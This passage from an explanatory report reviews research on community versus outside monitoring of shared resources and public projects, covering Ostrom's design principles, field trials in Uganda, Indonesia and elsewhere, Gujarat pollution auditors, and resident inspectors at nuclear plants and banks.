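Rustagi's later paper used methods meant to account for how groups had formed and for pre-existing differences, and the result held. *Forest conservation effectiveness of community forests may decline in the future* followed forests over time, using tree-cover records for all of Cambodia, and found that deforestation and degradation fell after a community forest was established. It found no sign of recovery in forests that were already damaged, and the newest community forests were not effective. New groups may need time, and the keenest communities, or those with the most promising forests, may also have signed up early. In either case, the early groups' results are a poor guide to how later groups will perform.

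### Farmers' canals, government canals and parks

The best-known comparison between local and outside management comes from Nepal, where farmers built and ran many irrigation systems and government agencies built and ran others. Wai Fung Lam, a political scientist who worked with Ostrom, compared them on three measures: the condition of the canals, how much water reached farmers at the far end in different seasons, and how much the land produced. After controlling for environmental differences between the sites, he found that the farmers' systems did better on all three measures and that few performed as badly as the government ones. Ostrom's colleagues later extended the data to 229 systems and confirmed the result.

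The water supply at the far end of the canal is especially informative because farmers near the source can always take more than their share, and those downstream find out when the canal runs dry. If water still reaches the far end, something is restraining the farmers upstream.

The advantage of farmer-run canals in Lam's comparison need not come from better monitoring. Farmers on these systems met every year, talked regularly, made their own agreements, appointed monitors and punished those who broke the rules. Because Lam compared two whole ways of running a canal, we can't separate the effect of local monitors from the rest. An agency that let farmers write the rules but sent its own inspectors might or might not have done nearly as well. Farmers may also have built their canals on easier sites, and Lam could control only for the differences he had measured.

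Hayes and Ostrom (2005), in *Conserving the World's Forests*, questioned whether government reserves with strict limits on use, which many conservationists favour, are the only way to conserve forests, or even a reliable one. They cite a World Conservation Union survey, which found that only 1 per cent of forest reserves in ten countries were secure from threats. They also cite a study by the conservation group WWF of more than 200 protected areas in 37 countries, which found that the legal arrangements were mostly sound but staff frequently failed to monitor the reserves and enforce the rules. Some guards faced hostility, and those in the Río Plátano reserve in Honduras often received death threats.

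Tanya Hayes then used the international forest database to compare 76 protected government forests with 87 other forests, which had public, private or communal owners. A forester or ecologist had rated how dense each forest was for its type of region. Hayes found no significant difference between the two groups, which is good evidence that declaring a park isn't enough to produce a denser forest. The result doesn't show that communities do better than governments, because the second group also included government land. It also doesn't compare monitors, since a park may employ villagers and a village forest may have official guards. Governments may also put parks where forests are most threatened, which would hide some of the parks' benefit.

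Ambika Gautam and Ganesh Shivakoti studied two forests in the hills of Nepal that had different arrangements for guards. At Jylachitti, the users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. At Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards and the users had no part in supervising them. By the end of the study, people were taking too much from Dhulikhel. This is almost exactly the contrast needed to test Ostrom's fourth principle, but the two forests also had different rules. The municipality at Dhulikhel had banned villagers from taking anything, even fallen twigs and the leaves they used for animal bedding. The guards may have been lax because the users couldn't dismiss them, or perhaps no guard could have enforced such an unpopular ban.

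Outside monitors in these studies were often badly funded, too. WWF found that parks with adequate budgets were better managed, and that protected forests in Europe had on average eight times the budget of those in Latin America. European parks also scored much higher on management. Some of the poor record of outside monitoring may therefore be due to low funding, and villagers might not outperform well-paid inspectors who were there just as often.

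### What the reviews of Ostrom's principles found

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) comes closest to testing Ostrom's fourth principle across many places. It draws 77 cases from 91 published studies and records, for each case, whether the community managed its resource successfully over the long term and which of Ostrom's principles it satisfied. The review splits the fourth principle into two parts, whether monitors were present and whether those monitors were users or accountable to users. Entries were left blank where a study was unclear.

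| | Successes | Failures | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors present | 32 | 10 | 76% |
| No monitors | 3 | 18 | 14% |
| Monitors accountable to users | 27 | 1 | 96% |
| Monitors not accountable to users | 2 | 8 | 20% |

Of the factors examined, accountability had the strongest association with success. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), it scored 0.79, compared with 0.59 for the presence of monitors and 0.40 for graduated sanctions.

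The bottom half of the table may be the nearest thing in this literature to a large comparison of community monitors with outside ones. Cox and colleagues seem to have usually judged accountability only where there were monitors, since 42 cases had monitors and 38 have an entry for accountability. If so, communities whose monitors answered to the users nearly always succeeded, and those whose monitors answered to somebody else mostly failed. That would support the boldest claim, that local monitors do better than outside ones. But only ten communities in the comparison lacked accountable monitors, and some of their monitors may have answered to a local boss rather than a government.

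About half of the 77 cases have no entry for accountability. A writer who admires a village's guards is more likely to explain who hired them, so the missing entries may not be random. If five of these cases were failures with accountable guards, the success rate in the third row would fall from 96 to 82 per cent, which is still high.

The ranking of the principles also depends on how cases are counted. In the 2009 working paper, which covered 112 studies, quick, low-cost conflict resolution had the best record, with 44 cases in favour and 2 against. Accountable monitoring had 49 in favour and 5 against. In the published version, conflict resolution dropped well down the list and accountable monitoring rose to the top. Both versions support accountable monitoring, but its first place in the published one means little.

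Enthusiasm for Ostrom doesn't seem to explain the support that Cox and colleagues found for her principles. They compared the 60 studies that set out to evaluate the principles with the 31 that never mentioned them. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the first group averaged 3.60 and the second 3.97, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers' impressions of a study conflicted with its author's conclusions, they followed the author. Most of the criticism they found was theoretical, and little of it was based on cases.

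They could not check for groups that left no trace. In a hypothetical case, 100 villages begin patrolling their forests. In 60 of them, the forest declines anyway and the patrols stop. The other 40 continue, and 30 of those have good forests when a researcher arrives ten years later. The researcher finds that 75 per cent of the villages with patrols are successful, although only 30 per cent of those that tried patrolling succeeded. The 60 that gave up also look like villages with no monitoring and poor forests, so their failed patrols appear in the data as evidence for monitoring.

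Nearly half the forests in Chhatre and Agrawal's sample had degraded, and the review of the principles included many failures, so neither covered only successes. In Himachal Pradesh, Agrawal and Chhatre chose forests by altitude and type of institution, not by condition, and point out that no complete list existed from which to draw a random sample. All this makes it less likely that the researchers favoured successful cases, but villages that had already given up patrolling are still missing. Counting them would require following every group from the day it began to patrol, as a randomised trial can.

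## What happens when community and outside monitoring are tested in experiments?

Randomised trials choose by lottery which communities get monitors, and their results include communities that later give up monitoring. In several such trials, monitoring by users has shown weaker results than in the surveys of canals and forests. Across six countries, paid local monitors reduced the use of shared resources only modestly. A large Indonesian trial compared government auditors with villagers monitoring the same kind of project, and the auditors did much better.

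Most of the trials compared community monitoring with no added monitoring, so they can show whether community monitoring helps, but not whether an outside inspector would have done better. What counted as monitoring also varied widely, from measuring tree stumps for pay to attending a meeting.

### Talk, fines and outside rules in the laboratory

The experiments began in the laboratory. In 1992 Ostrom and the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner published results from games played in groups of eight. Each participant divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return fell as the group put more into it. As on Hardin's pasture, each person gained by putting in more than was good for the group. In some groups participants could talk before deciding, in others they could pay a fee to fine another member, and in some they could do both.

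Letting participants talk helped a good deal, even though nobody could enforce a promise. Fines without talk helped much less, because participants spent most of their gains on punishing one another. The groups that talked and then chose to have fines did best. This supports Ostrom's view that people can restrain themselves without an outside enforcer, and suggests that penalties work better when the people subject to them have agreed what the penalties are for.

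In a study published in 2000, Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran a similar game in villages in rural Colombia, where people depended on local forests. Participants decided how much time to spend gathering firewood from a shared forest. Some groups could talk between rounds. Others faced an outside rule that limited gathering, with a small chance of an inspection and a fine. The groups that talked did better than the groups under the rule. The rule didn't leave people better off, although standard economic theory predicted that even a rule this weak would. The villagers had shown some regard for one another before the rule took effect, and they behaved more selfishly under it.

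Economists call this crowding out. An outside rule can weaken the motives that were already restraining people, perhaps because they come to feel that the inspector is now responsible for the forest. The fine calculation for canals can show when this matters. To the gain *G*, the chance of detection *p* and the fine *F*, add *R*, the weight a villager gives to the neighbours' losses. The villager holds back when

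*R* + *p* × *F* ≥ *G*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *G* is 10 and *R* is 12, so the villager holds back without any rule. An agency then introduces a fine of 40 and catches one offender in twenty, which adds an expected cost of 2. If the villager still cares as much about the neighbours, the total is 14 and the rule does no harm. If the rule reduces *R* to 5, the total is 7 and the villager takes the wood. The agency could make up for this loss by catching at least one offender in eight, which would raise the expected fine to at least 5. Crowding out is therefore a much stronger argument against weak outside enforcement than against an inspector who is likely to catch people.

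Later laboratory work mostly supports the value of discussion. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) summarises several studies in which people took less once they knew how much the group was taking and could discuss it. In some of these, discussion reduced harvesting at least as much as an imperfectly enforced outside rule did. Compulsion may also be a poor way to get people to share information. *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020) compared a mandatory information-sharing scheme with two voluntary ones and found that average extraction could be lower under voluntary sharing.

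These games leave out an important way of cheating, because the experimenter can see everything that participants take and nobody can go to another forest. Participants in a laboratory also have no landlord or village head to fear.

### Paid monitors in six countries

The largest field test so far covered 747 communities in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Tara Slough, Daniel Rubenson and colleagues coordinated six trials with similar designs so they could pool the results, and published them in 2021. They randomly assigned monitoring to 400 communities and left 347 without it. The table's details for each country come from Purohit's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*.

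| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water in cities | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
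| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

In every country except China, the programme began with workshops, usually led by a non-governmental organisation and community members. People from the community then trained as monitors and were paid to report monthly or quarterly for at least a year. They shared their findings with their neighbours through leaflets or meetings, and usually with the body managing the resource. Where they could, the researchers measured the resource itself, using satellite images of forests, chemical tests of water and wells' electricity use.

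Communities with monitors used or polluted the resource less than those without. Their members were also more satisfied with the resource and knew more about it, including who was supposed to manage it. All these effects were modest. The reductions were largest where overuse had been most severe, which makes sense, since a community that already looks after the resource has less to gain from a monitor.

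The trials assigned monitoring to communities at random, and resource use still fell. This partly answers the worry that monitoring only looks effective because well-run communities choose it. But the communities weren't always representative of places with a problem. WUR, the Dutch university at Wageningen, reports that the Costa Rican researchers drew their 161 communities from those that had expressed interest in taking part. After a year, the Costa Rican estimates were all in the hoped-for direction, with less pumping, cleaner water and happier users, but they were imprecise. The programme still seemed at least as cost-effective at saving groundwater as another programme in the region that encouraged households to install water-efficient technology.

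In five of the six countries, at least 80 per cent of the chosen communities monitored the resource in every quarter of the year. In Brazil, monitoring started low and declined. Purohit suggests this was because the partner organisations had less of a presence on the ground and some communities couldn't use the measuring instruments. Outsiders had started the monitoring, trained the monitors and paid them in all six countries, so it is not surprising that monitoring was weakest where the outsiders were least active. The results cover a year of paid monitoring, so they don't show whether anyone would continue once the pay stopped.

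These monitors fit the definition of a community monitor because they belonged to the group they watched, but they fit it less well because an outside organisation paid them. Ostrom considered it very important that users could sack a lazy guard, and the programme gave them no obvious equivalent of that power.

Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, meaning people's disapproval of damaging the resource and their willingness to help protect it. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, a difference the researchers attribute to the institutions each place already had. Crowding out may explain the decline in Peru, because people who once watched the forest without pay may leave the work to a paid neighbour. But the main threat there was loggers from outside, and reading a report to the community does little to shame people who live elsewhere.

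### A forest trial that pushed the cutting elsewhere

The villages in the Ugandan trial already had most of what Ostrom recommended. Eisenbarth and colleagues worked in 110 villages with legal rights to manage a shared forest. The villages had clear boundaries, graduated sanctions and ways of settling disputes, and forest users negotiated the rules with the National Forest Authority. Outsiders did most of the monitoring, which took place at least weekly in three out of four villages. Residents volunteered to monitor in only 8 per cent of villages. The trial was therefore unusual in adding the one missing principle to places that had the others fully or in part. 3ie (2025), an organisation that reviews evaluations of development programmes, puts community management and community monitoring in a single category in its review of 60 land-management programmes.

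Six residents in each chosen village learned to record felled trees, cut branches, grazing and charcoal-making along set paths into the forest. The researchers paid them to do this every month for a year and to present the results at a village meeting, with a poster for people who couldn't read. Fifty villages got this programme, ten got both this and a second programme, and fifty got neither.

The monitors did their job fairly well, reporting nine times in twelve months on average. In villages with monitors, 74 per cent of households said that somebody had measured the forest, compared with 28 per cent in the others. Attendance at forest meetings rose from 37 to 49 per cent. But the estimated effect on overall forest use was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

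Satellite images suggested why. Along the monitored paths, villages with monitors lost 0.2 per cent of the forest and villages without them lost 0.4 per cent, a difference of about 450 square metres per village. But villages with monitors lost about 12,600 square metres more than the others in less closely watched forest nearby and in forest next to neighbouring villages. Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that at least some people moved their cutting because they feared punishment.

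The evidence for the saving inside the monitored area is weaker than the evidence for the loss outside it. The saving was only marginally significant, and it depended on how the researchers accounted for similarities between nearby patches of forest. The loss outside was 28 times as large as the saving, so people can't simply have moved the same clearings elsewhere. They may have switched from taking a few scattered trees, which a satellite can miss, to clearing patches that it can detect. Checking only the monitored paths would have made the programme look like a modest success.

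This trial also partly compares community monitoring with outside monitoring. Villages without the programme still had whatever patrols outsiders had been making, so the results show what paid residents added to existing arrangements. The residents added information and discussion, but no measurable protection for the forest as a whole. The effect was no larger in villages that had little monitoring at the start. The forests near these villages had been shrinking faster than the national average while outsiders were monitoring them, so the results don't mean that the outside monitors were good.

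### Auditors and villagers on Indonesian roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested outside audits and monitoring by residents on the same projects. The study covered 608 villages in East and Central Java that were about to surface a dirt road with rocks, sand and gravel. A national programme funded by the World Bank paid for the work, and a typical grant of about $8,800 was larger than the village's annual budget. An elected local team bought the materials and hired the workers. Some teams stole from the project, usually by claiming for more materials than they used or by charging for labour that villagers had given free.

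The programme already had safeguards. The team received the money in three instalments, and had to explain its spending at an open village meeting before it received the next instalment. Only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, and most of those who came belonged to the local elite. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head, who sent the invitations, could fill the room with supporters. A government agency also audited about 4 per cent of the projects.

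Olken used separate lotteries to choose which villages would get stronger external audits and which would get stronger monitoring by residents. In 283 villages, officials learned before building started that the agency would certainly audit them and read out its findings at a public meeting. In about two-thirds of all the villages in the study, his team sent out 300 or 500 invitations to each accountability meeting. Half of these villages also received anonymous comment forms with the invitations. Villagers put the completed forms in sealed boxes, and a member of the research team read a summary aloud at the meeting.

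Olken measured theft by comparing what each village said it had spent on its road with what the road had probably cost. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained, and other members of the team asked suppliers about prices and workers about their pay. To allow for materials that normally disappear during construction, Olken had four short test roads built without any theft. On average, about 24 per cent of the money was missing.

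| Change and type of spending | Missing without the change | Missing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain audit, main road items | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations, main road items | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms, main road items | 25.2% | 22.8% |
| Invitations, materials only | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| Invitations, unskilled labour only | 36.9% | 18.0% |

The audits cut missing spending by about eight percentage points, or nearly a third. For the road alone, one of Olken's three statistical methods gave an estimate of only 4.8 points, but all three gave about nine when he included the culverts and retaining walls. The invitations and comment forms made a difference of two or three points, which could easily have been chance.

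The invitations did change the meetings. About 15 more people came to each one, an increase of 40 per cent, and nearly all the newcomers were ordinary villagers. Meetings became about 50 per cent more likely to discuss a problem that might involve corruption. Where villagers also had comment forms, meetings were more likely to take serious action, such as replacing a supplier, demanding money back or asking for an outside audit. But serious action was rare, at 3 per cent of all meetings, so even a large proportional rise added few cases. Olken estimated that the forms led to serious action in an extra 3.8 per cent of villages. The share of money missing was about 18 percentage points lower in villages that took such action than in the others. Even if the action caused that whole difference, the forms would have cut average losses by only about 0.7 of a percentage point.

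Villagers did much better at protecting wages. The invitations roughly halved the share of labour spending that went missing, although the estimate is smaller and not statistically significant under a method that gives less weight to extreme villages. Unskilled labour was only a fifth of the road budget, so this 19-point fall lowered the missing share of the whole budget by less than 4 points. The invitations had no effect on missing spending for materials, which took up most of the budget.

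Villagers in Olken's study seem to have known less about missing wages than about overpriced materials, since their suspicions of corruption were somewhat related to overpricing and almost unrelated to missing wages. But Olken thinks they had a stronger reason to act on the wages. If the team had charged for work that a villager had done for free, that villager could hope to get the money. Missing gravel made the road worse for everybody, so each person could leave it to someone else to complain. The invitations also did less to protect wages when more of the workers came from outside the village and couldn't attend the meetings. Olken calls this evidence speculative because the teams chose whom to hire, but it is what we would expect from the second-order free-rider problem.

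Elites also affected the results. The comment forms reduced theft in some cases, but only where schools handed out all of them. When neighbourhood leaders distributed the forms, they gave a disproportionate number to their supporters. Olken also assigned the distribution method by lottery, so this is better evidence than a comparison between villages that happened to have strong or weak elites.

### Why did the audits work, and why didn't they work better?

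In villages that were certain to be audited, about a fifth of the money still went missing. Auditors found some fault in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but most of the faults were in the paperwork, such as a missing receipt or a purchase without written bids. A missing receipt is suspicious, but it can't prove theft in court, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Some officials may have found other ways to benefit. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road if the village faced an audit, in a sample where 30 per cent of households had such work. The auditors didn't check for nepotism. The relatives might have been good hires, but Olken found some signs that the jobs were favours.

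The auditors' scores broadly agreed with those of Olken's own engineers, who had filled in the same checklist without sharing the results, and villages with better administrative scores had less money missing. This suggests that the auditors were not simply taking bribes to ignore problems. It may have helped that the government employed them, whereas factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors. Olken found no difference between villages that the auditors visited during construction and those they visited only at the end, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any correction the auditors made.

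This threat depended partly on the villagers. Auditors presented their findings at a public meeting, where officials might have to explain themselves or return money in front of their neighbours. The audits had most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimated that missing spending in those villages would fall to about 6 per cent. These village heads had to worry that voters would punish them for what the auditors found. Villagers were poor at detecting the theft of materials, but their votes probably made the audits more effective.

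The two changes also differed greatly in size. The chance of an audit rose from 4 percent to 100 percent, while attendance at the meetings rose by about 15 people in villages of 2,500 adults. Every village, including those that received no invitations, already had public meetings and an elected project team. In the trial, a large increase in auditing therefore had more effect than a moderate increase in participation. Olken didn't test what would happen if villagers hired a trained engineer to inspect the road. He did calculate that the audits were worth their cost, which matters to a government choosing between these two policies.

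### Can villagers put pressure on a clinic?

The best-known success for community monitoring came from health clinics in Uganda. In *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson (2006) tested citizen report cards, which gathered information about a clinic's services from its patients and staff to help rural communities hold the clinic to account. In the version published in 2009, they reported large improvements, including heavier infants, more immunisation and fewer deaths among children under five. Other researchers and aid organisations copied the idea.

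*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) describes a larger trial modelled on an earlier one and run about ten years after it, also in Uganda. The trial covered 187 clinics and 7,288 households in 16 districts, with data collected in three yearly waves. In randomly selected communities, organisers told residents about their rights as patients, clinic use and the health of the local population. Residents and staff each drew up plans, then met to agree on a joint "social contract" setting out what each side would do.

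The results were much weaker. Patients received slightly better treatment and were slightly more satisfied. But they didn't use the clinics more, and on average no health outcome, including child mortality, had improved significantly after eight or twenty months. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that worked on the wider 376-clinic project, also reports no evidence that residents monitored the staff more closely or put more pressure on them.

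Raffler and colleagues designed the trial to separate three ways the programme might work. Citizens might press the staff to do better. They might visit the clinic more, which could save lives even if treatment stayed the same. Or the staff might work harder because the organisers' reports made them feel watched or want to do better. Only the last seems to have happened, so a programme meant to create community monitors did a little good by acting as a mild form of outside oversight.

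Residents had good reasons to stay quiet. Clinics were short of staff and medicines, and staff pay was low and irregular. Complaining to the local nurse could not fix any of this. Many people also had other options. Households needing treatment went to a government clinic only 45 per cent of the time. They also paid for private care, treated themselves or visited traditional healers. By contrast, a farmer on a Valencian canal could hardly get water elsewhere.

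The researchers think health conditions at the start explain much of the difference between the two Ugandan trials. Björkman and Svensson worked when those conditions were considerably worse, so simple improvements could have saved more children. In the later trial, child mortality did fall in the areas where it had been highest and development lowest. Similar programmes in other countries roughly fit this pattern, with larger effects in places that started in worse health. Luck may also explain some of the difference, because smaller trials are more likely to produce unusually large estimates by chance, and people copy the trials with striking results. The later trial also examined many subgroups, most of which showed no effect, so its one encouraging subgroup result calls for some caution. The comparison across countries makes luck a less likely explanation for that result, but it covers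 only six settings.

### Where did monitoring by users succeed?

| Experiment | What the researchers added | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's laboratory games | Talk, fines or both | Neither | Talk with fines the group chose did best |
| Firewood game in rural Colombia | Talk among users | A weakly enforced outside rule | Talk did better |
| Six-country trials | Paid local monitors | No added monitoring | Modest fall in resource use |
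| Ugandan forests (Eisenbarth and colleagues) | Paid local monitors | Existing patrols, mostly by outsiders | No overall fall in use; more loss in less-watched forest |
| Indonesian audits (Olken) | Certain government audit | A 4 per cent chance of audit | Missing spending fell by about 8 points |
| Indonesian meetings (Olken) | Invitations, with or without comment forms | The usual village meetings | No clear overall fall; fewer missing wages |
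| First Ugandan clinic trial (Björkman and Svensson) | Citizen report cards | Clinics without them | Large health gains |
| Later Ugandan clinic trial (Raffler and colleagues) | Information, plans and meetings | Clinics without them | Slightly better treatment; no added citizen pressure |

A proper test of Ostrom's fourth principle would give two sets of monitors the same training, hours and access and vary only who could dismiss them. None of these experiments did this, so the strong association between accountable monitors and success in the case studies still lacks experimental support. The trials do give some idea of when monitoring by users is likely to work.

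Of the conditions for effective community monitoring, a personal stake has the clearest support. Javanese villagers defended their own wages but largely ignored the gravel and other materials, much as a farmer watches the neighbour whose turn to take water comes just before his own. Monitors must be able to see an offence, but that isn't enough, because Olken's villagers had suspicions about the materials and still did little. What monitors see can also mislead them. In the Ugandan forests, trees became safer along the paths that residents walked each month but disappeared elsewhere, so monitors need to see the places where offenders could go instead.

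Community monitors also need protection from powerful neighbours. The comment forms worked only when they bypassed the village leadership, and without written invitations most people would have stayed away from the meetings. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a 2025 review, stresses that users must know one another and communicate. That familiarity helps them build trust, but it also makes it risky to accuse the village head in public, more so than for an auditor who leaves the village after the meeting. Olken made the forms anonymous for this reason.

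Finally, somebody must be able to act on what the monitors find. Patients in the later Ugandan trial could complain, but they had little power over nurses employed by the government. Villagers in Java could refuse to approve the next instalment of road money, but they seldom took any serious action. The forms made them somewhat more willing to act, apparently because they learned from the summary that many of their neighbours shared their doubts. Villagers had more power at elections, and the auditors' evidence seems to have mattered most there.

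## What keeps outside inspectors honest in other industries?

The auditors who reduced theft from Indonesian road projects worked for the government. In many industries, though, the firm under inspection chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a customer. Accountants who audit companies work on these terms, as do many certifiers of food, timber and carbon offsets. An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

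### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for filing false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

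In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen by lottery, kept the old system. The researchers assigned each of the other factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

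Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also rechecked some factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The clearest evidence of cheating was in the readings for soot and other particles in boiler smoke. The auditors, hired by the factories, reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41 per cent were. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

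| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' "within the limit" readings over rechecks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but a remaining cluster of particle readings just below the limit shows that some continued. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories that had not hired them, so the improvement can't be due to more honest firms joining the new system.

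Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste, a fall of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit. Many factories were so far above the limit that they would still have exceeded it. The estimated overall reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if a few extremely dirty factories are given less weight.

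Honest auditing hardly raised the share of readings within the limit, because only the dirtiest factories cleaned up much. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in more than 70 per cent of the cases where it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of those where it found pollution slightly over the limit.

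This experiment comes closer than any of the community trials to showing that it matters whom a monitor answers to. The auditors were outsiders under both systems and had the same access to the factories. But the reform combined random assignment with higher pay and rechecking, so Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each contributed. They also warn that the engineers might have begun colluding with the auditors if the reform had lasted longer. They tentatively estimate that it cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly by reducing harm from pollution.

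### When does an honest report pay?

A short calculation shows why the auditors lied and how the reform changed their minds. Suppose that an honest report of a violation costs the auditor the client's future business, which is worth *V*. A false report keeps that business, but there is a chance *q* that somebody discovers it. The auditor then loses *L*, which includes any fine, the certificate and work for other clients. Lying brings an expected gain of *V* − *q* × *L*, so an auditor who cares only about money reports honestly when

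*q* × *L* ≥ *V*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the client's business is worth 100 and the loss from discovery is 400. To deter false reports, at least a quarter of them must then be discovered. If only one in ten is discovered, the loss must be at least 1,000. In Gujarat, an auditor could in theory lose the right to work, so *L* was large on paper. But the regulator thought the reports were so poor that it barely reviewed them, which left *q* close to zero.

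The reform changed all three terms. Random assignment removed most of *V*, because a factory could not hire a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. Rechecking raised *q*. Better pay raised *L*, because an auditor excluded from the scheme would lose more.

Auditors still had a reason to cheat, because inventing a reading is cheaper than taking one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit. If rechecks exposed one false report in five, getting caught would have to cost an auditor with no client to please at least 130,000 rupees, or nearly three audit fees, to remove the financial gain from cheating. The accuracy bonus was meant to reduce this incentive, and the pollution levels that auditors reported rose sharply as soon as it began. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign the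 bonus by lottery.

An auditor's incentives depend more on who chooses the auditor than on who pays. A factory that had to pay a fixed fee to an auditor it couldn't select or fire couldn't offer that auditor future business. Nuclear power companies in the United States are in roughly this position. Their fees cover much of the cost of federal regulation, but they do not choose their inspectors.

### Inspectors who stay inside the firm

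AI companies that admit outside evaluators cite the precedent of government inspectors stationed inside banks or power plants. These inspectors see much more than a visitor does, but they also meet the same managers every day. An inspector on a government salary has no client to lose, but daily contact may lead them to value friendly relations, easy cooperation or the prospect of a job at the firm, any of which can take the place of *V*.

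American banking supervisors have long kept teams of examiners at the largest banks. Examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of these banks, had legal powers and a close view of the banks, but they did not prevent the risk-taking that led to the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why. His report described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One supervisor told him they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

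Similar complaints resurfaced in 2014, when the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs. Segarra said the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften her criticism of how the bank handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. The recordings and Beim's interviews can't show how common such deference was, but they show that inspectors employed by an outside body are not necessarily independent.

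The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing "resident inspectors" at nuclear power plants in 1978. Before then, inspectors travelled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to LegiStorm's *Is It Working*, a summary of a government audit. Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors. They visit the control room, read operators' logbooks, watch equipment tests and check that managers have fixed known faults. They also work some nights and weekends, and employees can bring safety concerns to them.

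Several rules keep these inspectors at a distance from the people they watch. The NRC discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, and they must disclose any existing relationships. They can stay at one plant for at most seven years. Under NRC guidance (2026), they must also spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, so that they don't treat one plant's habits as normal.

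Rotation can force inspectors to leave a complicated plant soon after they have learned how it works. The NRC used to limit inspectors to five years at a plant. Its staff (NRC, 1997) thought the limit had helped keep inspectors objective, but proposed testing a seven-year limit to better balance objectivity and experience. A replacement usually overlaps with the departing inspector for about three months, which preserves some of the departing inspector's knowledge. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors, by contrast, did little good, because the next auditor also needed to please the factory.

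Resident inspectors' contribution to safety is hard to measure because every operating reactor has them, leaving no comparison group. One NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed, but that account doesn't show how often this happens or whether visiting inspectors would have found the same problems.

The NRC is now cutting back on inspections. Its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the total reduction in baseline inspection hours at 38 per cent, including proposed changes to security inspections, and justifies it partly by the plants' improved performance. Resident inspectors will stay, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter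 asking the agency to justify its wider programme of changes and questioning the changes' combined effect on safety and independent oversight. A good safety record alone doesn't show whether a plant needs less inspection or whether the record is partly the result of inspection.

### State and federal supervisors at the same banks

Banking offers better evidence on how an inspector's employer affects the result. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many smaller American banks, on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two applied the same rules to the same bank, with data from 1996 to 2010. Because neither the bank nor the supervisor chose whose turn it was, the comparison is much fairer than one between banks with different supervisors.

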